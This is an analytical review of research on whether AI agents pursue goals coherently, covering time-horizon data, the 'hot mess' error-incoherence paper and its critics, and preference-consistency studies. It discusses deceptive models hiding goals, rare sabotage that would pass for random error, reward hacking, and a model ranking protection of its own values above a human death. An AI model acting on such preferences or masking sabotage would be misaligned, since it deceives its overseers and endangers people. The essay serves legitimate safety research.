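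The results suggest that such training works, although the team measured them itself. On 22 machine-learning competitions, with up to 12 hours for each, the original model did well enough for a medal in 24% of cases and Agents-A1 in 44%. A specialist trained to use tools improved from 33% to 83% on a customer service test. That gain may be misleading, because the original model's official score on the test was 81%, which the team failed to reproduce. On a second test of everyday services, the specialist improved from 26% to 44%.

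### Long tasks inside AI companies

Agents do less well on real work than METR's horizons suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 commentary, Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task agents can complete 80% of the time inside each company. He estimated about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as high, respectively.

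Part of this gap comes from how the two sources measure time. METR's tasks are meant for skilled people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows it well might work as much as ten times faster. Even after adjusting for that, a factor of three or four would remain. Real tasks are also less clearly defined, and success often depends on what colleagues need.

OpenAI's agents have nonetheless improved quickly. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises figures that the company published in November. By those figures, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents still failed or needed human help on most tasks of either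 length.

These figures don't fit a constant rate of failure either. At a constant rate, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks should complete about 21% of six-hour tasks (0.46 squared), but OpenAI's agents completed 35% of the longer group. One possible reason is that researchers hand over a long task only when it seems to suit an agent. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, so some of the progress since March may come from people choosing tasks better.

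Success varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored a model's training, but in only 25% when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models. Monitoring requires patience more than invention, so if agents failed mostly because they couldn't stay on a task, we might expect them to do poorly at it.

People still provide much of the direction. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, but staff said that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra had come mostly from people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, where METR found that researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks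 from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic still plan the months-long projects and choose the goals that agents pursue for hours at a time.

### Persistence without a lasting goal

In 2023, the best model had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a few minutes. By late 2026, the best models could complete some that take a week. This progress is evidence against the view that language models will always lose track of long tasks. But in the simulated shop that Shi and colleagues built, some models gave up or miscounted the days over the course of a year, and METR's tasks are too short to reveal such failures.

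METR's measurements can't show whether models have cross-context goals. Each run has its own instructions and its own score, so a model with the same extra goal in every run would score the same as one with no goal beyond its instructions, unless the extra goal interfered with the work.

Agents-A1 is more informative, because its developers had to combine several kinds of long task in one model. After the imitation stage, the model had improved at most long tasks but had become slightly worse at following detailed instructions. The team blamed a conflict between the habits that suited different tasks. They resolved it by training a single model on six areas of work, with a different specialist guiding it in each. They deliberately preserved each area's habits and didn't try to give the model one purpose that covered them all.

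This is roughly what optimists mean by competence built on context-bound heuristics, and it produced a more persistent agent. But the training also rewarded success in many different settings, which is when Christiano expects a model to start wanting reward itself. The team's tests measured how well Agents-A1 did its assigned work, so they don't show whether it also learned to want something that all those tasks had in common.

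## Whether model errors become more random or more consistent

METR's time horizons show how often models succeed, while Hägele and colleagues studied how models fail. They asked whether more capable models will fail by consistently aiming at the wrong outcome or by acting in ways that serve no goal. They ran their experiments in the summer of 2025 and published them in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Theirs is the main study of error-incoherence, and the dispute it started shows how easily people can misread the measure.

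### Splitting an error in two

A bathroom scale can be wrong because it always shows too much, which is bias, or because its reading changes each time someone steps on it, which is variance. Suppose a person weighs 70 kg and the scale shows 72 kg and then 74 kg. The average reading is 3 kg too high, so the squared bias is 9. Each reading is 1 kg away from that average, so the variance is 1. The average squared error is 10, the sum of the two:

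Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, or 0.1 for this scale. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and the errors before dividing:

Error-incoherence = (sum of variances) / (sum of errors)

The result is 0 if a model gives the same answer to a question every time and 1 if its average answer is always right. Because the result is a proportion, it can rise even as the model makes fewer errors.

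Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model's weights fixed and asked it the same question repeatedly. Answers to multiple-choice questions aren't numbers, so they mainly scored these with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. They also tried squared differences between the probabilities and found similar trends.

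### What the models had to do

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The models answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark and general-knowledge questions from MMLU, with at least 30 attempts at each question. The researchers put ten different sets of worked examples before each question and took three answers with each set. They used only 5,700 of the MMLU questions.

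They asked Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models to give a probability for each option instead of choosing one. A model that rated B and C about equally likely could then report this every time, instead of having to pick B in one attempt and C in the next.

The software repair tasks were 500 problems from SWE-bench. Each model worked in a simple loop with a command line and had to finish within an hour and 250 messages. If an attempt reached either limit, the researchers scored it as though the model had changed nothing.

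The models also answered questions about their own safety, such as whether they wanted to survive or would accept changes to their training objective. Some of these questions were open-ended. Bias is hard to define for such questions, so the researchers converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and measured only how much those numbers varied.

To check how many attempts were needed, they asked o3-mini each GPQA question 100 times. Estimates for the whole set settled after around 30 attempts per question, though estimates for a single question may need more.

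### Longer attempts and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them, and software repairs by how many actions it took. Error-incoherence was higher for tasks with longer attempts. This held for all the models and kinds of task, and they consider it their most robust finding.

Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty could explain why error-incoherence is higher when they reason longer. To test this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, so that both halves contained the same questions. The models did about equally well in both halves, but error-incoherence was still substantially higher in the longer half.

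A second critic on LessWrong thought this comparison didn't settle the matter, because thinking longer about a question may expose someone to more ways of getting it wrong. Suppose that on a multiple-choice question, quick mistakes always lead to B, while C and D look plausible only after a long chain of reasoning. Long attempts would then produce more varied errors than short ones, even with the same accuracy. The extra variation would come from the question and wouldn't be evidence about the model.

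The cause could also be uncertainty. If a model happens to begin an attempt without a clear idea of the answer, it may both reason for longer and give an unpredictable answer. Another of the paper's experiments makes this more plausible. Developers let users set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Raising the budget on GPQA improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so making most of the models think for longer made their errors a little more consistent. Long reasoning may therefore be a symptom of whatever makes the errors inconsistent, rather than the cause.

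Hägele and colleagues didn't test what causes the trend. They suggest that variance accumulates over a long run unless something corrects it. It does, but consistent errors also accumulate, and can do so faster. As an illustration that is not in the paper, suppose each step moves an agent off course by a random amount with a variance of 1, plus a constant 0.1 in one direction. After *n* steps, the variance is *n* and the squared bias is 0.01*n*². Variance makes up 91% of the error after ten steps but only 9% after 1,000. For long runs to become more random, the effects of small slips must grow, as when one wrong edit sends the rest of a software repair in a new direction.

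One commenter thought the finding was trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes but have no reason to cause more deliberate misbehaviour, so mistakes must make up a larger share of failures. This assumes that ordinary mistakes are scattered, and many aren't. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found consistent errors in models' predictions of scientific advances. When asked whether an advance was feasible, all but one of the models leaned clearly toward either yes or no. The models were also overconfident and tended to expect advances too late. These patterns appear across many questions, not repeated attempts at one, but they show that difficult work can produce systematic mistakes without any hidden goal.

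### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, which they used as a measure of difficulty. Larger models did better in every group and improved fastest on the hardest questions. As size increased, errors became more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the researchers describe the second trend as noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions and so made up more of the remaining error.

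A similar pattern appeared on GPQA and in Google's Gemma 3 family. Meta's Llama 3 was an exception on MMLU, where its error-incoherence on the hardest questions did not rise with size. Overall, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argued that the paper emphasized its results selectively. Its abstract states that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but he pointed out that in most experiments, incoherence stayed the same or fell with size. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the fifth. He thought the upward slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise.

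Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments. Two of the paper's three main comparisons showed a clear increase in incoherence with intelligence, and one was mixed. But one of these two is his own survey from 2023, and the other used tiny models trained on a single mathematical task. The mixed comparison is the only one that measured ordinary language models. The paper's more careful statement, that greater size doesn't reliably make errors more consistent, fits the evidence much better than the claim that it makes them more random.

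Research comparing different models suggests that errors are becoming more consistent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options of a four-option question, this would happen a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that similarity between models rises strongly with their capability, even after allowing for the answers they both get right. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly.

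These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues. Several models may alternate between the right answer and the same plausible wrong answer. Each model's errors would count largely as variance, because its answer changes from attempt to attempt, but all the models would make the same mistake.

### How improvement can make errors look more random

For a single automatic test, simple arithmetic shows what the squared-error measure captures. The arithmetic in the next few paragraphs is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Suppose a model's code passes a test with probability *q*, and that a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The average score is *q*, so:

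Error = 1 − *q*

Bias² = (1 − *q*)²

Variance = *q*(1 − *q*)

Error-incoherence = *q*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*) = *q*

Error-incoherence on a single test is therefore the pass rate. A model that passes 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that passes 10% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.1, although the two are equally predictable.

With more than one test, error-incoherence can rise or fall as the model improves, depending on which test it improves on. Suppose it passes the first test 90% of the time and never passes the second. The variances add up to 0.09 and the errors to 1.1, so error-incoherence is 0.08. If the model learns to pass the second test half the time, the variances add up to 0.34 and the errors to 0.6, so error-incoherence rises to 0.57. If it instead learns to pass the first test every time, error-incoherence falls to 0.

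This arithmetic applies only to the squared-error measure, which the paper used for its main results on SWE-bench. It doesn't by itself explain why errors are more random in longer attempts, because models scored worse on the repairs that took more actions, and on a single test a lower pass rate would reduce error-incoherence.

The KL measure has a similar weakness, according to *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), which recalculated it for models that name a single option. If the most common answer is the right one, the bias almost vanishes and nearly all the error counts as variance, however rarely the model gets the question wrong. To a close approximation:

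Bias² is proportional to (share of the most common answer − share of the right answer)

Variance is proportional to (1 − share of the most common answer)

Suppose the right answer is A, and a model answers A 10 times and B 20 times. Its error-incoherence is 0.5. If the model improves to 20 As and 10 Bs, its error-incoherence rises to 1, although its answers vary as much as before. The score stays at 1 if the model then answers A 29 times out of 30. A model that guesses evenly among the four options also scores close to 1, so a high score can mean either that a model is nearly always right or that it is guessing.

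The criticism applies most directly to the Qwen3 results, which are the main evidence about size, because the researchers asked the other models for probabilities. But it can't explain all of the Qwen3 results. On easy questions, larger models had higher accuracy and lower error-incoherence, the opposite of what this weakness alone would produce. This is probably because the larger models no longer made occasional slips, so most of their remaining errors came from the few questions they always got wrong.

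Both measures also count the difference between success and failure as variation. In the invented database migration, three runs out of ten failed. If each failed run broke a different test, the squared-error formula gives 0.9. If all three mangled the postal codes in the same way, it gives 0.7. The score is only slightly lower when the failures are identical because the seven successful runs still differ from the three failures.

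*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) avoids this confusion by proposing separate measures of whether an agent consistently succeeds or fails at the same task, takes similar actions in a similar order, and has similar costs each time. An agent that passes a test 99% of the time is very consistent in its outcomes, even though its error-incoherence on that test is 0.99.

### Small models that imitate an optimiser

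Hägele and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model first learns the right goal or first learns to pursue a goal reliably. They trained small models to imitate a program that looks for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function had four variables and was shaped like a valley, much steeper in some directions than in others. The program produced 20,000 paths, each starting at a random point and moving downhill in 4,096 steps of equal size. The models learned to predict the next step as a string of digits.

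The models had between about 47,000 and 5 million weights. After training, each one followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Larger models got closer to the lowest point. As size increased, bias shrank much faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Small models left the correct path early and got stuck, which kept their variance down. The researchers concluded that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to follow it through a long series of actions.

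RobertM objected that the small models were biased because they lacked ability, not because they tended toward a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein found this distinction unclear, since a lack of ability can itself make a model tend to behave in a certain way. But the distinction matters for safety, because a model that always stops halfway down the valley has the same bias as one that is trying to reach a point halfway down, yet only the second would overcome obstacles to get there. A fall in bias may therefore mean that the models became more skilled, and is little evidence of whether they would otherwise have pursued a wrong goal.

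The variance in this experiment also differs from the variance on GPQA, because it came from different starting points rather than repeated attempts. The models always chose the most probable next digit, so a model that started twice from the same point would follow the same path. Because the training data contained only one goal, the experiment couldn't show what happens when a model has learned several.

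### Combining several attempts

A system can easily reduce its error-incoherence if it can make several attempts and combine them. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from statistical theory, variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of answers in a group, while bias stayed the same.

Suppose that variance makes up half of a model's error. If a system averages eight independent answers from the model, the variance falls to an eighth and makes up only 11% of the remaining error. The system makes fewer errors, and they are more consistent, although the model's weights haven't changed.

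Hägele and colleagues point out that combining several attempts is often impractical in the real world, because an agent can't undo many of its actions, such as sending an email. It is easier in software work, where a company can run a migration on several test copies and use the best result. How random a system's errors are therefore depends partly on the program around the model and on whether mistakes can be undone.

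### Hidden goals and rare failures

Much of the criticism concerned the word "incoherence", which the paper's defenders agreed had caused confusion. One commenter compared this to a problem described in the 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, in which a researcher names a property of a program after a human trait, studies the property, and then announces discoveries about the trait. RobertM noted that by the paper's definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this. It is an odd use of the word, but it isn't a flaw in a measure of how much error is random and how much is consistent.

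RobertM's more important objection was that the measure is a poor guide to danger. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth. Almost all of its error would be variance, but he saw no reason to conclude that the model wouldn't pursue goals against his interests. Sohl-Dickstein thought this would be much better than the reverse. If such a model pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, the goal would probably differ between rollouts and change over time.

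They also disagreed about deceptive models, which behave well under observation to pursue a hidden goal later. RobertM wrote that the paper basically assumed such models don't exist. Sohl-Dickstein replied that they fit the paper's framework neatly, because a deceptive model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want, so its errors would be mostly bias.

That holds only if the model acts on its hidden goal in most of its attempts at a task. Suppose it sabotages one attempt in 100, always for the same purpose, and passes the rest. Its pass rate is 0.99, so its error-incoherence is also 0.99, and the sabotage would look like random error. To discover the goal, researchers would have to compare the failures with one another, which neither the squared-error measure nor the KL measure does.

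Gwern objected that excellent players sometimes act at random on purpose. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move at random a third of the time, and a measure that counts variation as a flaw might classify this strategy as incoherent. Gwern added that variety is valuable in creative writing, where a perfectly consistent model would be largely useless.

This objection is weaker against the experiments Hägele and colleagues ran. Exam questions have one right answer, so a model gains nothing by varying its response. On SWE-bench, the researchers scored the test results, so two very different programs counted as identical if they passed the same tests. The objection would become serious if someone applied the measure to negotiation, security or other work with an opponent, where an unpredictable agent may be highly competent.

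*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong critique, argues that the incoherence measure combines problems with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier. It may fail to look for information that would have revealed a danger. Or it may understand the situation and still choose badly because training gave it poorly adjusted values. The post predicts that lost instructions cause most of the randomness on long tasks, and proposes testing this by repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision to see whether the agent then acts correctly. If it doesn't, researchers could prompt it to ask for more information before deciding.

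The post reports no results from these tests, but they would be useful because an agent that recovers after a reminder probably already had the right goal. The post's explanation, that models lose track of their instructions, seems more plausible for software repairs than for GPQA, where the whole task is one short question. Error-incoherence rose with length on both tasks, so lost instructions are unlikely to be the only cause.

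### Extrapolating to more powerful systems

Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state leads to the next according to some rule. Systems that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, so the probability of picking one at random is zero. The researchers conclude that we shouldn't expect AI to act as an optimiser without considerable effort.

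RobertM replied, in text written by Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero. Language models do both because developers train them for these abilities rather than picking them at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point, since almost every property we want in a system takes hard work.

The argument, then, gives no reason to think that making a system pursue a goal reliably is harder than giving it the right goal. Both properties are rare among possible systems, and developers work hard to produce both. Experiments are needed to find out which one training achieves first.

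RobertM also rejected extrapolating from small models to superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein replied that much of the recent progress in AI rests on scaling laws, regular relationships between a model's size and its error. Those found in small systems have often held in much larger ones. He expects such measurements to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

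He is right that measurements, where they apply, deserve more weight than intuition. But the best-known scaling laws describe a model's total error, which falls steadily with size. Error-incoherence is a ratio of two falling quantities, and in the Qwen3 experiments it fell on easy questions and tended to rise on hard ones. Questions that are hard for today's models may be easy for their successors, and the trend for easy questions may then apply to them. Hägele and colleagues would answer that people will give those successors harder tasks. If so, a forecast depends on whether tasks get harder faster than models improve, which the paper doesn't measure.

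### What the revision changed

The researchers revised both the paper and the accompanying blog post after the criticism. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the post, which he said they had written much more hastily than the paper. Hägele and colleagues had written in the conference abstract that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act. In the revised abstract, they wrote that the models' failures become more incoherent.

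The first version of the blog post by Hägele and colleagues, as RobertM quoted it, had the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence". They changed it to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent", a claim the experiments can support. They had described the results as "evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents, and now describe them as "a piece of evidence". They also added a limitations paragraph explaining that their method needs a clear target and so can reveal little about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

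The post still illustrates the danger with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. The revised abstract still predicts that AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. This prediction needs much more support than the rest of the paper provides, because it is about the goals of future systems, while the paper's evidence is about the mix of random and consistent errors on tests.

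### From errors on tests to future goals

RobertM objected that AI companies are deliberately building systems that pursue long-term goals coherently. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the companies work hard to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on how much of it is bias and how much is variance. This is a good answer, but it also means that error-incoherence is a by-product of training, and the pressure to reduce total error gives us little reason to expect it to rise or to fall.

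Reinforcement learning could make the remaining errors more consistent. A method that compares several attempts at the same task provides more training signal when some succeed and others fail, which is why Agents-A1 selected research questions that the model got right some of the time. If every attempt fails in the same way, there is no success to reinforce. Training may therefore remove scattered errors first and leave the consistent ones. But when a model first becomes able to solve a new kind of problem, it usually does so unreliably, which adds variance. Which effect is larger could differ between models.

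Hägele and colleagues recognise another limit, which concerns the objective that developers train for. They divide bias into two parts:

Bias = Bias(mesa) + Bias(spec)

The first part is the average difference between what the model does and what the training objective rewards. The second is the difference between that objective and what the developers wanted. The researchers believe the second part was negligible in their experiments, because a right answer is exactly what the developers wanted. They worry that when the objective is poor, the second part would come to dominate as models improve, because better training reduces the first part and the variance but can't correct a mistake in the objective.

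The paper therefore predicts that very capable models will fail consistently whenever developers reward the wrong thing, so the researchers want more work on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure success. The experiments couldn't detect the kind of goal that Christiano expects, because a model that cared only about reward would try to answer exam questions correctly and might make no errors.

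The findings are more directly relevant to Soares's prediction that a model will pursue targets nobody trained it for, but they are only weak evidence about it. A pessimist and an optimist would both expect a model from 2025 to give scattered wrong answers to difficult science questions, so observing such answers gives little reason to favor either view. Even a model with a lasting goal of its own would usually gain nothing by choosing a particular wrong answer about organic chemistry.

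## Whether stated preferences become more consistent

Few training tasks reward a model for ranking hypothetical outcomes consistently. If more capable models do so anyway, pessimists can argue that coherence is a by-product of ability.

### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and required them to answer A or B. The researchers asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes, so they got a probability for each pair instead of a single answer.

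They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Since choices vary, the function gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns a difference into a probability, so that no difference means 50%. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1 and a spread of 0.6, while a horse has an average of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8. The model should then choose the kayak 73% of the time. A computer searches for the utilities that best reproduce all the choices. If many choices are circular, no utilities will reproduce them well, so the quality of the fit is a measure of consistency.

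The researchers used MMLU scores to measure capability and found that more capable models were more consistent by every measure. Their preferences were firmer, and their fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. The largest models had circular preferences over fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences over 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to the three pairwise comparisons are circular.

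Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a model values an uncertain event at the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a model should value a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election at about the weighted average of its values for victories by the individual candidates. The error in these valuations correlated at −0.68 with MMLU scores, so more capable models usually had smaller errors.

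Some inconsistency remained even in strong models. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered A regardless of which option was listed first. It always chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. The researchers concluded that a model may answer A every time to express indifference when the format doesn't allow it to say so. This could also explain why Claude Sonnet 4 kept switching its answer about being disconnected in the experiments by Hägele and colleagues.

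When a model's answer depends on the order of the options, averaging over both orders turns it into a 50% preference and greatly improves the fit. But an agent doing real work usually faces a choice only once, in one order, so there is nothing to average. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options and found that some gave the same answer in both orders less than 10% of the time.

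The rise in consistency is evidence against the claim that more intelligent systems have less coherent preferences. It is weaker evidence that long tasks make preferences coherent. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model, trained to work through problems in writing. The utilities of the more capable models also resembled one another, even across developers, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models were trained on much the same text. A model that predicts human writing well should also predict fairly consistently what people would prefer, as both optimists and pessimists would expect.

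### Testing preferences on improved options

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They propose a harder test, in which a model that prefers A to B should still prefer A after someone improves A.

The researchers took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a ladder. The versions differ in quality or severity, not number, so a ladder might go from a poor generator to an excellent one. After checking the ladders with GPT-5.5, the researchers kept 100 of 146.

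Each model then compared each of the seven versions with the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed in half the trials. This gives a series of seven win rates for every ladder and statement, where a win rate is how often the model chose that version. The study's main percentage is the share of a model's 3,000 series in which the win rate never falls as the outcome improves.

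Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a failure with an invented series:

10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75%, 90%

Suppose researchers had asked only about the first, fourth and seventh versions and found win rates of 10%, 50% and 90%. A utility function can fit these answers perfectly. If the comparison statement has a utility of 0 and the combined spread is the unit, the three versions have utilities of −1.28, 0 and 1.28.

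The researchers then ask about the fifth version. If utility rises evenly from the fourth version to the seventh, the fifth should have a utility of 0.43 and win 67% of the time. It wins only 48%, which implies a utility of −0.05, slightly below the fourth version's. If the model still prefers the fifth version to the fourth in a direct comparison, no single set of utilities can explain all its answers.

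Real models often failed this way. When GPT-5.4 compared two versions of the same outcome without reasoning first, it chose the better one 99% of the time, but only 41.3% of its series never fell. In the clearest failures, a model's preferences form the kind of circle that a money pump exploits, because it prefers the better version to the original, the original to the comparison statement, and the comparison statement to the better version.

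The test is very strict, however. The average score was 59.5%, but each series has six steps, and a fall at any one of them counts as a failure. A model with an 8% chance of a fall at each step would score only about 61% (0.92⁶), and a difference of one answer in 20 is enough to cause a fall. Neighbouring versions are also much closer in value than most of the outcomes in a random triple, so the two studies contradict each other less than it seems. Capable models rank very different outcomes consistently and make more mistakes when the options are close.

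### Reasoning and size

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without reasoning. The table gives the share of series that never fell.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

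The smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 58.2% with reasoning, more than the middle model (54.1%) or the largest (41.3%) scored without it. The middle model also scored higher than the largest when both used reasoning. The researchers conclude that reasoning matters more than size, and suggest that distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger one's output, may make preferences more coherent.

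That conclusion is based on one family of models. Reasoning made little difference to Opus 4.6 and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Size was also a weak predictor across families. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights and no reasoning, scored 60%, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

Even the gains in the GPT-5.4 family may be smaller than they look, because a flat series passes. If a model prefers a kayak to every version of some minor benefit, the benefit's win rate is 0% throughout. That preference is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the model responds to improvements. With reasoning on, the share of series with a clear upward trend fell in all three GPT-5.4 models (in Mini, from 82.3% to 70.0%). Reasoning may have led the models to settle firmly on one side, which would leave fewer close choices to get wrong.

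Another of the study's measures supports this suspicion. The researchers used a version's place on its ladder to predict choices they had set aside, then repeated the prediction with the places shuffled. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reasoning raised the real score's margin over the shuffled one from 0.24 to 0.26 for Nano and from 0.18 to 0.22 for the full model, but lowered it from 0.26 to 0.25 for Mini. These changes are far less impressive than the jumps in the table.

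The effect of reasoning also depended on the subject. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 56% to 90% on ladders about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. The exact figures mean little, because only four ladders were about life and species and only one was about religion. Ajayi and colleagues think reasoning helps a model use an ordering it has already learned but doesn't create one where the training texts disagree.

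For the pessimists, the important question is whether *training* a model to reason makes its preferences more consistent. The study doesn't test this directly, because it switches reasoning on and off in an already trained model. Developers train models to reason mainly so that they will solve problems, so any gain in consistency is probably a by-product. This gives the pessimists some support, but a better test would compare a model before and after that training.

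The study's closest comparison is between two versions of GLM-4.5. The version with only pretraining scored 10.1%, while the finished model scored 79.5% without reasoning. But the finished model's training covered much more than reasoning, and the researchers had to score the early version by the probabilities it gave each answer. Many of the early version's series also fell steadily as the outcomes improved, so part of its low score reflects a consistent trend in the wrong direction.

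Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) cite both studies in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* and predict that models will become more coherent. They write that reasoning reduces incoherence but don't mention the exception, GLM-4.5. They also note that developers have begun to train for consistency directly, by teaching models to behave the same way when two prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail. If this becomes common, rising consistency will be weaker evidence that coherence is a by-product of capability.

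### New wording and new settings

Simple rewording seems to have little effect on recent models' decisions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical decisions. Rewording a case changed fewer than 9% of their decisions on average. Repeating the same wording changed 3%, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. The models changed their decisions much more often when the researchers reversed the values at stake.

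*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models choices such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour painting out of the rain first. Across 262 reworded questions, the researchers found no reliable change in how often the models put the living creature first. They caution that other rewordings might have an effect.

Changing the task around a question has a much larger effect. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices, either alone or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared countries on questions such as which has cooler people or a higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task changed the choices significantly in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording and 5% for changing how much randomness the model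 used.

In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities to choices among 50 outcomes from Mazeika's study. The overall rankings were very similar in all five settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied between settings, and for a typical pair the highest rate was about 2.5 times the lowest.

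In a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing a human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other settings. A safety test that used only one setting could therefore miss or exaggerate this preference.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive. For a typical pair of outcomes, Claude's highest exchange rate was 3.7 times its lowest, compared with 1.7 times for Llama 3.1 8B. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if greater capability gave models one stable set of preferences.

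Claude may instead have been choosing what suited a school essay, with no change in its own preferences, since a better writer adapts more to its audience. The researchers didn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the choices depend on context, as optimists predict, although the stable overall ranking shows that this dependence has limits.

### From answers to actions

To begin testing whether models act on their preferences, Mazeika and colleagues asked them open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is much better than chance when there are many paintings, but the models only had to name a choice and gave up nothing by making it.

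*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models. The utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. The figure for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was 93.6%, so this kind of test now barely distinguishes weak models from strong ones. The paper still reports a gap between utilities and behaviour. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* similarly found that models didn't perform better when working towards outcomes they had said they preferred.

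Preferences can also change when a model has to deal with someone else. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard preference questions with their choices in strategic games. The models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment in the questions than in the games. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that people's behaviour often departs from their stated preferences too. Such a gap therefore doesn't prove that a model has no preferences, but it does mean that we can't infer its likely conduct from its answers.

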